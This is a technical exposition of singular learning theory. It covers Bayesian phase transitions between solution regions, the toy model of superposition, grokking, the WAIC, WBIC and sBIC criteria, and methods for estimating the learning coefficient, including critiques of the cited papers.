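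The table uses population losses, but the posterior depends on the losses on an actual dataset. If the better region reproduces the true distribution, the log-likelihood ratio between the two best settings has a standard deviation of about 0.14 per observation, or 13.5 over 9,118 observations. This variation can move the threshold by roughly 1,500 observations in either direction, so the posterior will switch regions at different sample sizes for different datasets from the same source.

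With more than two regions, some may never have the lowest free energy. Dividing the free energy by $n$ gives $L_i+\lambda_i(\log n)/n$, so the posterior concentrates on the region where this sum is smallest, and the weight on $\lambda_i$ shrinks as data accumulate. If we plot each region as a point with $\lambda$ on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical axis, only points on the lower-left edge of the convex hull can have the smallest sum. A region with intermediate $\lambda$ and loss that lies above the line joining two others does not have the smallest sum at any $n$, again apart from the constants.

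### First-order and continuous transitions

Physicists call a transition first-order if the first derivative of the free energy jumps. Within region $i$, the derivative with respect to $n$ is about $L_i+\lambda_i/n$. In the worked example, this derivative drops by about 0.009 as the posterior shifts to the second region, so the transition is first-order. At finite $n$, however, the drop is spread over the range of $n$ where both regions have noticeable posterior mass.

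In a continuous transition the preferred setting moves gradually, and no distant region takes over. The two-dimensional Gaussian whose allowed means are $(w,w^2/2)$ is an example. Let the true mean be $(0,t)$. Apart from terms that don't depend on $w$, the loss is

$$\tfrac12(1-t)w^2+\tfrac18w^4.$$

The best setting is $w=0$ for $t\le 1$ and $w=\pm\sqrt{2(t-1)}$ for $t>1$. Up to an additive constant, the minimum loss is $t^2/2$ before the transition at $t=1$ and $t-\tfrac12$ after it, so its first derivative in $t$ is continuous and its second derivative drops from 1 to 0. The learning coefficient is 1/4 at the transition and 1/2 on both sides of it.

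The transition at 9,118 observations came from collecting more data of the same kind. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, instead change the data distribution to try to control which solution a network learns. They train transformers to classify bracket sequences, on data that two algorithms fit perfectly. One algorithm checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other only checks that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Since the losses are equal, the principle implies that the posterior should favor the solution with the lower $\lambda$. They estimate how much each training example affects the $\lambda$ of each solution and adjust the data to raise the $\lambda$ of the one they don't want. Retraining on the modified data changes the proportion of networks that learn each algorithm.

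The exact $\lambda$ can't explain this if the adjustment only reweights existing examples. When a solution fits every example perfectly, $K$ is an average of nonnegative terms that are all zero at that solution. Giving the examples new positive weights changes $K$ by at most a constant factor, which doesn't change $\lambda$. Reweighting can still change $c_i$ and the posterior's excess loss at finite $n$, which sampling estimates of $\lambda$ measure.

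The prior can also cause a transition, since it enters through $c_i$. That effect turns out to be large in the best-studied example.

### Polygons in a toy model of superposition

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a small network in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In the version that Chen and colleagues analyse, the network takes six inputs, compresses them into two hidden values and tries to reconstruct the inputs:

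$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b).$$

$W$ is a $2 \times 6$ matrix and $b$ has six entries, so there are 18 parameters. In each example, one randomly chosen input is between 0 and 1 and the other five are zero. The loss is the average squared error.

Each column of $W$ is a vector in the plane that represents one input. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss has zero gradient when some of these vectors point to the corners of a regular polygon and the rest are zero. In the 6-gon, all six inputs have nonzero vectors. The 5-gon drops one input and always outputs zero for it. A variant, the $5^+$-gon, always outputs a small constant for the dropped input, which lowers the loss slightly.

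Each exact coefficient is half the number of directions that change the loss. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change it, so 17 of the 18 directions count at the 6-gon and $\lambda=17/2$. At the 5-gon, the unused arrow and its bias can also vary freely within limits, which removes three more directions and gives $\lambda=7$. The $5^+$-gon lacks this freedom because the bias must equal 1/12. The loss isn't analytic at the 4-gons, and Chen and colleagues have only estimates for those with six inputs.

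| Solution | Loss | Exact $\lambda$ | Estimated $\lambda$ (standard deviation) | Prior term in $c_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gon | 0.111 | Not known | 5.3 (0.04) | 2.00 |
| $4^+$-gon | 0.104 | Not known | 5.8 (1.5) | 2.00 |
| 5-gon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) | 3.62 |
| $5^+$-gon | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) | 3.63 |
| 6-gon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) | 6.38 |

The estimates are 6% to 17% above the exact values, and they rank the $5^+$-gon above the 6-gon although the two are tied. Chen and colleagues also had to choose the sampler's step size by hand for each group of solutions with similar loss.

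The 6-gon's loss is 0.02055 lower than the 5-gon's, and its $\lambda$ is 1.5 higher. Its weights are also larger, so the standard normal prior adds 2.75 more to its free energy than to the 5-gon's. The two free energies are equal when $0.02055n=1.5\log n+2.75$, which gives $n\approx601$.

To check this, Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior at a range of sample sizes, with ten datasets at each size and six Markov chains per dataset. They classified each sample by the number of corners its arrows formed and the number of positive biases. The leading shape changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 observations. With five inputs, it also changed from the 4-gon to the 5-gon, as predicted. The $4^+$-gon never led, as predicted, although it has a lower loss than the 4-gon. With four inputs, the 4-gon has zero loss and dominated at every size.

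This is a real success for the principle, because the coefficients in the main prediction were exact and nobody had fitted them to the samples. But the agreement on the number 601 is less impressive than it looks:

- The prior term does a lot of the work. Without it the threshold would be about 445, and the calculation leaves out the other constants in the free energy. Each unit of omitted constant would move the threshold by about 55 observations.
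- The likelihood as printed puts a factor of ½ on the squared error, and the losses in the calculation don't include it. With the ½ the prediction would be about 1,320. The match presumably means that the sampler's likelihood had no ½ either.
- The transition is gradual. Comparing only these two shapes, the formula has the 6-gon's share rising from 10% at 480 observations to 90% at about 720.

The useful range of sample sizes was also narrow. Below about 400 observations, many posterior samples weren't close to any known polygon, and at 4,000 most chains got stuck near the $5^+$-gon and rarely found the 6-gon.

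Changing a hyperparameter, such as the prior's width, can cause a transition without any new data. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the prior term becomes $2.75/\sigma^2$. At 800 observations the 6-gon leads when $\sigma=1$, but by the same calculation the 5-gon leads once $\sigma$ falls below about 0.66.

Chen and colleagues distinguish a global transition, in which the region with the most posterior probability changes, from a local one, in which any two regions swap rank. The $5^+$-gon overtakes the 5-gon at about 1,600 observations, but this transition is only local because the 6-gon already ranks first at much smaller sample sizes.

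### Do transitions in training have Bayesian counterparts?

Chen and colleagues also trained the network by SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a 4-gon. The training loss tended to plateau and then drop suddenly, and the plateaus matched the losses of the known polygons. The estimated $\lambda$ rose at each drop. A second experiment, with 400 runs started from posterior samples for $n=100$, showed the same pattern of falling loss and rising $\lambda$.

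The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that whenever training moves from one kind of solution to another, there is some sample size at which the posterior makes the same move. Eight kinds of transition occurred in training. For six of them the free-energy curves cross, for example at about 380 observations for the move from the $4^+$-gon to the 5-gon. The other two involve very degenerate 4-gons and tiny sample sizes, where the result depends on small errors in $\lambda$ and the constants.

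This is a weak test because if the loss falls and $\lambda$ rises, the curves always cross somewhere once the constants are left out. So the experiment mostly supports the simpler claim that $\lambda$ rises when the loss drops. The hypothesis doesn't specify when a transition happens in training, or imply that every Bayesian transition has a counterpart there. The clearest transition in the posterior, from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, never appeared in training. At 1,000 observations the formula gives the 5-gon less than 0.1% of the posterior, but SGD runs stayed there or at even worse solutions.

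### Grokking as competition between basins

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, but its accuracy on new data jumps only after much more training. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, interpret this as a move between two basins (low-lying regions of the loss landscape), both with almost zero training loss. The basin where the network generalises has a lower $\lambda$ than the one where it memorises, so the posterior puts more weight on it. They note that this explains which basin the posterior favours, and that the timing of the move depends on the optimiser.

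Here $\lambda$ changes in the opposite direction from the superposition result, where it rose at each step. This also does not fit easily with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. If both solutions have the same loss, the one with lower $\lambda$ has more posterior mass at every sample size, unless the constants favour the other, so there is no threshold at which the posterior switches and no corresponding transition to expect in training. A memorising solution also depends on the training set, so it isn't a fixed point in parameter space whose loss can be tracked as $n$ grows.

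The task is addition modulo 53, with 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs as training data. The network has one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their input. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimated $\lambda$ rose to a peak and then declined while training accuracy stayed flat and validation accuracy climbed. Higher learning rates went with lower peaks and less severe grokking. The estimates followed performance on new data even though they use only training data. The trace of the Hessian, a standard measure of curvature, followed the transition about equally well, but afterwards $\lambda$ kept falling while the trace rose.

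The paper's formulas don't support the proposed ordering. For $p=53$ and width $H=1{,}024$ they give:

| Solution | Formula for $\lambda$ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, first layer frozen | Between $\tfrac12p(2p-1)$ and $\tfrac12pH$ | 2,783 to 27,136 |
| Generalizing, all weights free | $\tfrac12H(3p-1)$ | 80,896 |

By these formulas, the generalizing solution is at least three times as complex as the memorizing one. The two values aren't directly comparable, because the first formula treats the first layer as fixed. The second value is also too high for this task. Even on all 2,809 pairs, the network has only 148,877 outputs, so $\lambda$ can't exceed half of that, about 74,400, at a smooth zero-loss solution of the kind the formula assumes. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that a trained network may effectively use fewer units, which would lower the second value. The network would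 have to use fewer than 344 of its 1,024 units for that value to fall below the top of the memorizing range.

In their experiments, the final estimate grew linearly with both $p$ and the width, as the second formula predicts. They treat the absolute size of the estimates as unreliable, so this result tests the predicted proportionality but not the predicted value. The evidence that $\lambda$ falls during grokking comes from the measured curve.

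Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, hypothesizes that the time between memorizing and generalizing in grokking grows exponentially with the drop in free energy. The hypothesis is based on Arrhenius's law, which relates the rates of chemical reactions to energy. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, only 168 grokked. Among those, the slope had the expected sign, but $R^2$ was low, so the free-energy change explained little of the variation in time. The signs in the printed formula also conflict with the hypothesis as stated in words, so even the slope is hard to interpret.

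The same test on 60 superposition models gave a slope with the opposite sign. The sign flipped back under a cruder method of detecting transitions, and Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive. The paper also reports that, on a sine-wave regression task, a wide memorising ReLU network had a lower estimated $\lambda$ than a generalizing linear model built from sines and cosines. This is evidence against a simple link between memorising and high $\lambda$, but it compares two different architectures, whereas the selection principle compares regions of one model.

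The weak results on timing aren't surprising, since in Arrhenius's law the rate of a transition depends on the height of the barrier between the two states. The free energy difference between two basins determines their relative posterior mass, but pairs of basins with the same difference can have very different barriers. Lakkapragada leaves a method for estimating the barrier to future work.

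## Bayesian prediction error and the criteria WAIC and WBIC

The free energy measures how probable a model makes the observed data. The generalization loss measures how well the model predicts new data, and in Bayesian prediction its leading correction is $\lambda/n$. The training loss also depends on another coefficient, the singular fluctuation $\nu$. Watanabe's criteria WAIC and WBIC estimate the generalization loss and the free energy, respectively, from posterior samples, without requiring the value of either coefficient.

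### Bayes and Gibbs prediction

A Bayesian can use the posterior to predict in two ways. Bayes prediction uses the average of the distributions $p(x|w)$ over the posterior, written $p^*(x)$. Gibbs prediction uses $p(x|w)$ for a single $w$ drawn from the posterior.

Bayes and Gibbs prediction each have a generalization loss and a training loss. For Bayes prediction, these are the averages of $-\log p^*(x)$ over fresh data and over the $n$ observations. For Gibbs prediction, they are the posterior averages of $L(w)$ and $L_n(w)$. Since $-\log$ is convex, the Bayes loss is never higher than the Gibbs loss.

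Let $L_0$ be the lowest population loss. Averaged over datasets, and up to terms smaller than $1/n$, the four losses are:

| | Generalization | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | $L_0+\lambda/n$ | $L_0+(\lambda-2\nu)/n$ |
| Gibbs | $L_0+(\lambda+\nu)/n$ | $L_0+(\lambda-\nu)/n$ |

*Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (2009) gives the same formulas for any inverse temperature $\beta$. To define $\nu$, take the variance of $\log p(x_i|w)$ over the posterior for each observation and add these up:

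$$V_n=\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{Var}_w[\log p(x_i|w)].$$

Then $\nu$ is half the value that the average of $V_n$ approaches as $n$ grows. In a regular model that can represent the true distribution, $\lambda=\nu=d/2$. With 10 parameters and 1,000 observations, the Bayes generalization loss is then 0.005 above $L_0$, and the Bayes training loss is 0.005 below it. In singular models, $\nu$ generally differs from $\lambda$ and can depend on the temperature.

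### Where the four formulas come from

The $\lambda/n$ term in the Bayes generalization loss follows from the $\lambda\log n$ term in the free energy $F_n$. The predictive probability of the next observation is the marginal likelihood of $n+1$ observations divided by that of $n$, so the average generalization loss is the average of $F_{n+1}-F_n$. The $\lambda\log n$ term contributes $\lambda\log(n+1)-\lambda\log n$ to this difference, which is about $\lambda/n$.

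A one-dimensional model gives all four. For the tanh unit with a true function of zero, the excess training loss was $nK_n\approx\tfrac12s^2-\xi s$, where $s=\sqrt n\,ab$ and $\xi$ is a standard normal variable that carries the noise. Keep this form, but let the prior density of $s$ be proportional to $|s|^{2\lambda-1}$, which gives the volume law with exponent $\lambda$ and $m=1$. Write $\langle\cdot\rangle$ for a posterior average. Integration by parts gives, for every $\xi$,

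$$\langle s^2\rangle-\xi\langle s\rangle=2\lambda.$$

The Gibbs generalization loss exceeds $L_0$ by $\tfrac12\langle s^2\rangle/n$, which equals $(\lambda+\tfrac12\xi\langle s\rangle)/n$. The excess Gibbs training loss is $(\lambda-\tfrac12\xi\langle s\rangle)/n$. Because $\xi$ is Gaussian, the average of $\xi\langle s\rangle$ over datasets equals the average posterior variance of $s$, which is $2\nu$. On average, the noise therefore raises the excess generalization loss from $\lambda/n$ to $(\lambda+\nu)/n$ and lowers the excess training loss to $(\lambda-\nu)/n$.

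To get from Gibbs to Bayes, expand the logarithm of an average:

$$-\log\langle p(x|w)\rangle\approx\langle-\log p(x|w)\rangle-\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}_w[\log p(x|w)].$$

The variance term lowers both losses by $\nu/n$ on average, which leaves $\lambda$ and $\lambda-2\nu$ as the coefficients of $1/n$. Watanabe's general proof applies similar steps in the coordinates that resolve the singularities.

### The equations of state

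Write $B_g$ and $B_t$ for the average Bayes generalization and training losses, and $G_g$ and $G_t$ for the Gibbs ones. Subtracting entries in the table gives

$$B_g-B_t=2(G_t-B_t),\qquad G_g-G_t=2(G_t-B_t).$$

Watanabe called these relations equations of state in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007). At another inverse temperature $\beta$, the factor 2 in them becomes $2\beta$. The relations don't require $\lambda$ or $\nu$ because all four losses depend on only two unknown numbers, $L_0+\lambda/n$ and $\nu/n$. The two training losses determine these numbers, and therefore both generalization losses. For example, $B_g=2G_t-B_t$.

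The earlier results assumed a realizable truth, according to the 2009 paper. Later proofs cover unrealizable truths too, under the relatively finite variance condition that the free-energy formula also needs. Watanabe's claim in the abstract that the relations hold for any true distribution, model and prior is therefore too broad.

### WAIC from posterior samples

The gap between Bayes generalization and training loss averages $2\nu/n$, and $V_n$ averages $2\nu$. The widely applicable information criterion therefore adds $V_n/n$ to the Bayes training loss $T_n$:

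$$\mathrm{WAIC}=T_n+\frac{V_n}{n}.$$

To compute it:

1. Draw parameter settings from the posterior at $\beta=1$.
2. Calculate the probability of every observation under every draw.
3. Average each observation's probabilities over the draws and take the negative logarithm. The mean over observations is $T_n$.
4. Take the variance of each observation's log probability over the draws. The sum over observations is $V_n$.

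Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability $w$, the prior on $w$ is uniform, and five tosses give four heads and a tail. The posterior is proportional to $w^4(1-w)$. A real calculation would use thousands of draws, but 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have nearly the right mean and spread:

| Observation | Probability under each draw | Negative log of the average | Variance of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
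| Each head | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.357 | 0.058 |
| The tail | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.204 | 0.451 |

So $T_n=(4\times0.357+1.204)/5=0.526$ and $V_n=4\times0.058+0.451=0.683$, which gives a WAIC of $0.526+0.683/5=0.663$. The exact posterior gives 0.672. Software often multiplies WAIC by $2n$, but the same model still has the lowest value.

### AIC, DIC and leave-one-out cross-validation

*Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) treats AIC, DIC and WAIC as different corrections to the error on the training data. For the five tosses, with exact posteriors, they give:

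| Method | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Bayes training loss, uncorrected | 0.520 |
| DIC | 0.647 |
| WAIC | 0.672 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.683 |
| AIC | 0.700 |

Five tosses are too few to rank the methods, but the example shows how they differ.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds $d/n$ to the training loss at the maximum-likelihood estimate. This correction is right for a regular model that can reproduce the true distribution, but it fails for a singular model for the same reason that BIC's parameter count does.

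The deviance information criterion (DIC) is the loss at the posterior mean of the parameters, $\bar w$, plus $p_D/n$, where $p_D=2n(\langle L_n(w)\rangle-L_n(\bar w))$ serves as the effective number of parameters. In a singular model, the posterior mean can be a very poor parameter setting. If the true function is $\tanh(x)$ and the model is one tanh unit, the posterior has two equal clusters, near $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Their mean is near $(0,0)$, where the network outputs zero. With 1,000 observations, $p_D$ is about $-390$. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) likewise calls the use of a point estimate questionable, especially in singular models. WAIC avoids this problem because it averages predictions rather than parameters.

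Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each observation from the other $n-1$ and averages the losses. It does not require refitting the model $n$ times, since

$$p(x_i|\text{the others})=\frac{1}{\langle1/p(x_i|w)\rangle},$$

where the average is over the full posterior. Write $\ell=\log p(x_i|w)$. The leave-one-out loss for $x_i$ exceeds its training loss by

$$\log\langle e^{-\ell}\rangle+\log\langle e^{\ell}\rangle=\mathrm{Var}(\ell)+\tfrac1{12}\kappa_4(\ell)+\cdots,$$

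where $\kappa_4$ is the fourth cumulant, which is zero for a Gaussian. WAIC keeps only the variance. The later terms become negligible as $n$ grows, and Watanabe proved that the two methods agree in this limit in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010). On average, each differs from the true generalization loss by an amount of order $1/n^2$.

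### When WAIC is unreliable

WAIC is inaccurate when the log probability of a single observation varies a lot over the posterior, because the terms it omits are then large. In the coin example, the tail's exact leave-one-out correction is 0.539, while the posterior variance of its log probability is 0.491. For each head, the two values are 0.069 and 0.068. The one surprising observation therefore accounts for about 90% of the gap between WAIC and exact leave-one-out cross-validation.

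Leave-one-out also has trouble with such observations. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) warns that the weights $1/p(x_i|w)$ can have large or infinite variance. Even in the coin example, the tail's weight, $1/(1-w)$, has infinite variance under a posterior proportional to $w^4(1-w)$. The exact leave-one-out loss is finite, but an estimate from posterior draws can be far off whenever a draw lands close to $w=1$. Statisticians often smooth the largest weights to reduce this problem. If the smoothed estimate clearly differs from WAIC, at least one of the two is unreliable.

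Watanabe points out that, in regression, leave-one-out requires the inputs to be independent draws, while WAIC requires only that the outputs be independent given the inputs. WAIC is therefore better suited to an experiment with fixed inputs, but it needs a large sample.

Even when the theory applies, WAIC is only correct on average over datasets. The expansions in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* imply that, for almost every dataset,

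$$(\text{Bayes generalization loss}-L_0)+(\mathrm{WAIC}-L_n(w_0))\approx\frac{2\lambda}{n}.$$

When the actual excess error after training on a dataset is unusually high, WAIC's estimate of it is unusually low. For a Gaussian with unknown mean and variance one, the actual excess error is $\xi^2/(2n)$ and WAIC's estimate is $(1-\xi^2/2)/n$. Both average $1/(2n)$. Leave-one-out cross-validation has the same defect, since it agrees with WAIC to this order. A small difference in WAIC between two models is therefore weak evidence about which one predicts better after training on the given dataset.

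### WBIC and the temperature 1/log n

The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion estimates the free energy instead. It is the average total training loss over a tempered posterior:

$$\mathrm{WBIC}=\langle nL_n(w)\rangle_\beta,\qquad\beta=\frac1{\log n}.$$

The subscript means that the average is over the posterior with the likelihood raised to the power $\beta$. With 10,000 observations, $\beta$ is about 0.109, so this posterior is much more spread out than the ordinary one.

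To derive the temperature, define

$$F(\beta)=-\log\int e^{-\beta nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

Then $F(0)=0$, $F(1)$ is the free energy $F_n$, and the derivative of $F$ at $\beta$ is $\langle nL_n\rangle_\beta$. Integrating gives an exact formula:

$$F_n=\int_0^1\langle nL_n(w)\rangle_\beta\,d\beta.$$

Statisticians can evaluate this integral by sampling at many temperatures, but that takes a lot of computation. The mean value theorem gives an alternative. It implies that the average loss equals $F_n$ at some inverse temperature $\beta^*$ between 0 and 1, and this $\beta^*$ is unique because the average loss falls as $\beta$ rises.

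By the volume law, $\beta nK$ has approximately a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda$ under the tempered posterior, so the average loss is about $nL_n(w_0)+\lambda/\beta$. The free energy is $nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n$ to leading order. Setting the two equal cancels the unknown $\lambda$ and gives $\beta=1/\log n$, so the same temperature works for every model.

WBIC matches the free energy only to leading order. Watanabe shows that WBIC contains a random term of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is zero in regular models and in many singular ones, including reduced-rank regression. WBIC also omits the $(m-1)\log\log n$ term in the free energy. For the tanh cross with $n=10{,}000$, using the same simplified $K$ as before and no sampling noise, WBIC is 3.49, compared with the true value of 2.72.

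Watanabe tested WBIC on reduced-rank regression with six inputs, six outputs and a true rank of 3. He generated 100 datasets of 500 observations and compared hidden widths from 1 to 6. WBIC was lowest at the correct width in every dataset. At that width it averaged 71.1 above the log loss of the true distribution. WBIC is $n$ times the Gibbs training loss at $\beta=1/\log n$, so its average excess should be $\lambda\log n-\nu$, which is 70.4 for $\lambda=\nu=13.5$. The experiment is an easy test, though, because the true function is one of the candidates and the noise is small.

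### sBIC and the circular problem

The $\lambda$ in the penalty $\lambda\log n$ depends on the true distribution, which a statistician choosing between models is trying to find. In *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, Drton and Plummer (2013; journal version 2017) avoid this circularity by averaging over the possibilities.

Suppose the candidate models include smaller ones contained in larger ones. For each model $i$ and each model $j$ inside it (or equal to it), let $\lambda_{ij}$ and $m_{ij}$ be the learning coefficient and multiplicity of $i$ when the truth is a typical member of $j$. If $j$ contained the truth, the marginal likelihood of $i$ would be roughly

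$$L_{ij}=(\text{maximum likelihood of }i)\times n^{-\lambda_{ij}}(\log n)^{m_{ij}-1}.$$

Drton and Plummer average $L_{ij}$ over $j$, weighting each $j$ by its posterior probability. Those probabilities depend on the marginal likelihoods that the method is supposed to estimate. The same unknowns $S_i$ therefore appear on both sides of the equation. If all models are equally probable beforehand, it is

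$$S_i=\frac{\sum_jL_{ij}S_j}{\sum_jS_j},$$

with sums over the models $j$ inside $i$, including $i$ itself. One can solve the system from the smallest model upwards, and it has a unique positive solution. The logarithm of $S_i$ is the criterion, sBIC.

Suppose there are only two models, the zero function and one tanh unit, and $n=10{,}000$. The tanh unit has $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$ if the true function is zero, and $\lambda=1$ and $m=1$ if the true function is a nonzero tanh function. The equation for its $S$ is quadratic.

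| Gain in maximum log likelihood over the zero function | sBIC penalty on the tanh unit | BIC penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | 9.21 |
| 20 | 9.19 | 9.21 |

When the tanh unit barely improves the fit, the true function is probably zero, and sBIC applies the small singular penalty. When the unit improves the fit a lot, the penalty is almost the same as BIC's.

sBIC matches the log marginal likelihood up to a bounded random error, which is better than WBIC's $\sqrt{\log n}$. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, also finds that sBIC chooses the correct rank more often than WBIC in simulations with 10 to 50 observations. Its drawback is that it needs $\lambda_{ij}$ for every pair of models. An upper bound can stand in for an unknown value, but a loose bound brings sBIC back towards BIC. Watanabe also objects to using the maximum likelihood in singular models, because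 it overstates the fit of the best true setting by much more than in regular ones.

### Choosing between the criteria

| Purpose | Criterion | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predict new data well | WAIC or leave-one-out | Posterior samples at $\beta=1$ |
| Find the model with the highest marginal likelihood | WBIC | Posterior samples at $\beta=1/\log n$ |
| The same, with known learning coefficients | sBIC | Maximum-likelihood fits and a table of $\lambda_{ij}$ and $m_{ij}$ |

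The two purposes can conflict, even with perfect estimates. The free energy is the total loss from predicting the observations one at a time, each from those before it, so it includes the poor predictions made when data were scarce. The generalization loss concerns only the next prediction. Suppose again that a simple model has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one and a $\lambda$ lower by 10. The complex model predicts better once $0.01>10/n$, that is, beyond 1,000 observations, but its free energy isn't lower until about 9,118. At 5,000 observations, WAIC should favour the complex model and WBIC the simple one. The same calculation applies to two regions of a single model, so the region with the most posterior probability isn't always the one that predicts best.

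Because their penalties are small in singular models, WAIC and WBIC can select larger models than AIC and BIC do. Watanabe considers this an advantage when no finite model is exactly true, but it makes the true model harder to find when there is one. For finding the true model, he recommends Jeffreys' prior, even though it increases prediction error.

*An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* relates the averages of the two criteria over datasets:

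$$n\,\mathbb E[\mathrm{WAIC}]=\mathbb E[\mathrm{WBIC}]-\lambda(\log n-1)+\nu\Big(\frac1{\log n}\Big)+o(1),$$

where $\nu(\beta)$ is the singular fluctuation at inverse temperature $\beta$. To derive it, subtract the average of $n\,\mathrm{WAIC}$, which is $nL_0+\lambda$, from the average of WBIC, which is $nL_0+\lambda\log n-\nu(1/\log n)$.

When $m>1$, the error is larger than the stated $o(1)$, because the proof applies a fixed-temperature expansion at a temperature that changes with $n$. For the tanh cross, this misses a term that tends to $m-1=1$. The effect appears even without noise, where the WBIC value of 3.49 is 1.1 below $\lambda\log n$.

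With the equation, one set of samples at $\beta=1/\log n$ could give both criteria, which would halve the sampling. But replacing $\lambda$ with an estimate introduces an error of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ in $n\,\mathrm{WAIC}$. At 10,000 observations, $\sqrt{\log n}$ is about 3, as large as many of the differences in $\lambda$ that the criterion is meant to detect. The paper reports no experiments.

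### Estimating λ from posterior samples

Since the average loss at inverse temperature $\beta$ is about $nL_n(w_0)+\lambda/\beta$, measuring it at two temperatures removes the unknown first term:

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\langle nL_n\rangle_{\beta_1}-\langle nL_n\rangle_{\beta_2}}{1/\beta_1-1/\beta_2}.$$

The two inverse temperatures used to estimate the learning coefficient should each be a constant divided by $\log n$. Watanabe used $1/\log n$ and $1.5/\log n$ in the reduced-rank experiment. For widths 3 to 6, the estimates averaged 13.44, 14.69, 15.74 and 16.53, compared with exact values of 13.5, 15, 16 and 17. Regular theory predicts half the parameter count, which is 36 at width 6, so the estimates clearly distinguish singular theory from regular theory.

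Toru Imai let the two temperatures approach each other. The ratio then becomes a derivative, which equals a variance at a single temperature:

$$\hat\lambda=\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta[nL_n(w)].$$

He tested it on data from a standard normal and a mixture of two normals, for which $\lambda=0.75$. Over 1,000 simulations with 1,000 observations each, the estimate averaged 0.764 with a standard deviation of 0.139. Watanabe had also suggested running the sampler at one temperature and reweighting the samples to approximate those at the other. With inverse temperatures $1/\log n$ and $2/\log n$, the estimate averaged 1.026 with reweighting, compared with 0.777 with two separate runs.

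Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, use $(\mathrm{WBIC}-nT_n)/\log n$, which replaces the loss at the second temperature with the Bayes training loss at $\beta=1$. They compared the methods on data from a Poisson distribution and a mixture of two Poissons, with 750 observations and again $\lambda=0.75$:

| Estimate of $\lambda$ | Mean | Variance |
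|---|---|---|
| Two temperatures, $1/\log n$ and $1.5/\log n$ | 0.777 | 0.0530 |
| Two temperatures, $1/\log n$ and $5/\log n$ | 0.773 | 0.0075 |
| Imai's variance | 0.754 | 0.0172 |
| Takio and Suzuki's difference | 0.758 | 0.0043 |

Some of their printed mean squared errors don't equal squared bias plus variance, but their estimator still has the smallest error after correction. They attribute its low variance mainly to the larger denominator. They leave the theoretical basis for the improvement open, but the four formulas partly explain it. The average of $\mathrm{WBIC}-nT_n$ is $\lambda\log n$ plus $2\nu(1)-\lambda-\nu(1/\log n)$, and the last three terms cancel in a regular, realizable model. Their estimator also tolerates sampling failures better, because a stray sample changes an average linearly but a variance quadratically. In one run with a mixture of four normals, where $\lambda=1.25$,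 a faulty chain gave an estimate of 1.59 with their method and 4.07 with Imai's.

For a single dataset, the guaranteed error of all these estimates shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, so going from a thousand observations to a million reduces it by a factor of 1.4. Averaging over many simulated datasets reduces the random part of the error but leaves any bias. Imai averaged over 100 datasets of 10,000 observations for binomial mixtures with one true component. His estimates were 1.29 for a model with three components and 1.66 for one with four, above the upper bounds of 1 and 1.25 that he quotes from Drton and Plummer. The second estimate is about a third too high, although the model has only seven parameters. The prior may be partly responsible, since his has infinite mass near success probabilities of zero and one.

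## The local learning coefficient of a trained network

The coefficient $\lambda$ in Watanabe's theorems depends only on the model and the true distribution, and it is the smallest local coefficient among the optimal parameter settings. Two networks with the same architecture and task therefore have the same $\lambda$, whatever each has learned. Settings with a loss above the minimum don't affect $\lambda$, although training often ends at one. In the toy model of superposition, for example, many SGD runs stayed at the 5-gon, which has a coefficient of 7 but doesn't affect the global $\lambda$ because the 6-gon has a lower loss.

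In *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023) proposed applying the theory to a small ball around the trained weights $w^*$, an idea Watanabe had sketched in his 2009 book. They call the resulting number $\lambda(w^*)$ the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Lau and colleagues published an expanded version in 2025 at the machine learning and statistics conference AISTATS.

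One of their examples has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. If $r$ is the distance of $(a,b)$ from the origin, the excess loss is

$$K=(a-1)^2\,r^8.$$

$K$ is zero on the line $a=1$ and at the origin. Near the line, $K$ grows quadratically in one direction, so the local coefficient is 1/2. Near the origin, $K$ is about $r^8$. The area where $r^8\le\varepsilon$ is $\pi\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so the coefficient there is 1/4, which is also the global $\lambda$. If training ends at $(1,\,0.3)$, the global value therefore describes the origin rather than the region around the trained network. With a flat prior and no sampling noise, the posterior mass near the origin is about $n^{1/4}$ times the mass near the line, or ten times at 10,000 observations. Counting flat directions would wrongly predict more mass near the line, because the origin is an isolated zero.

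### The definition and its conditions

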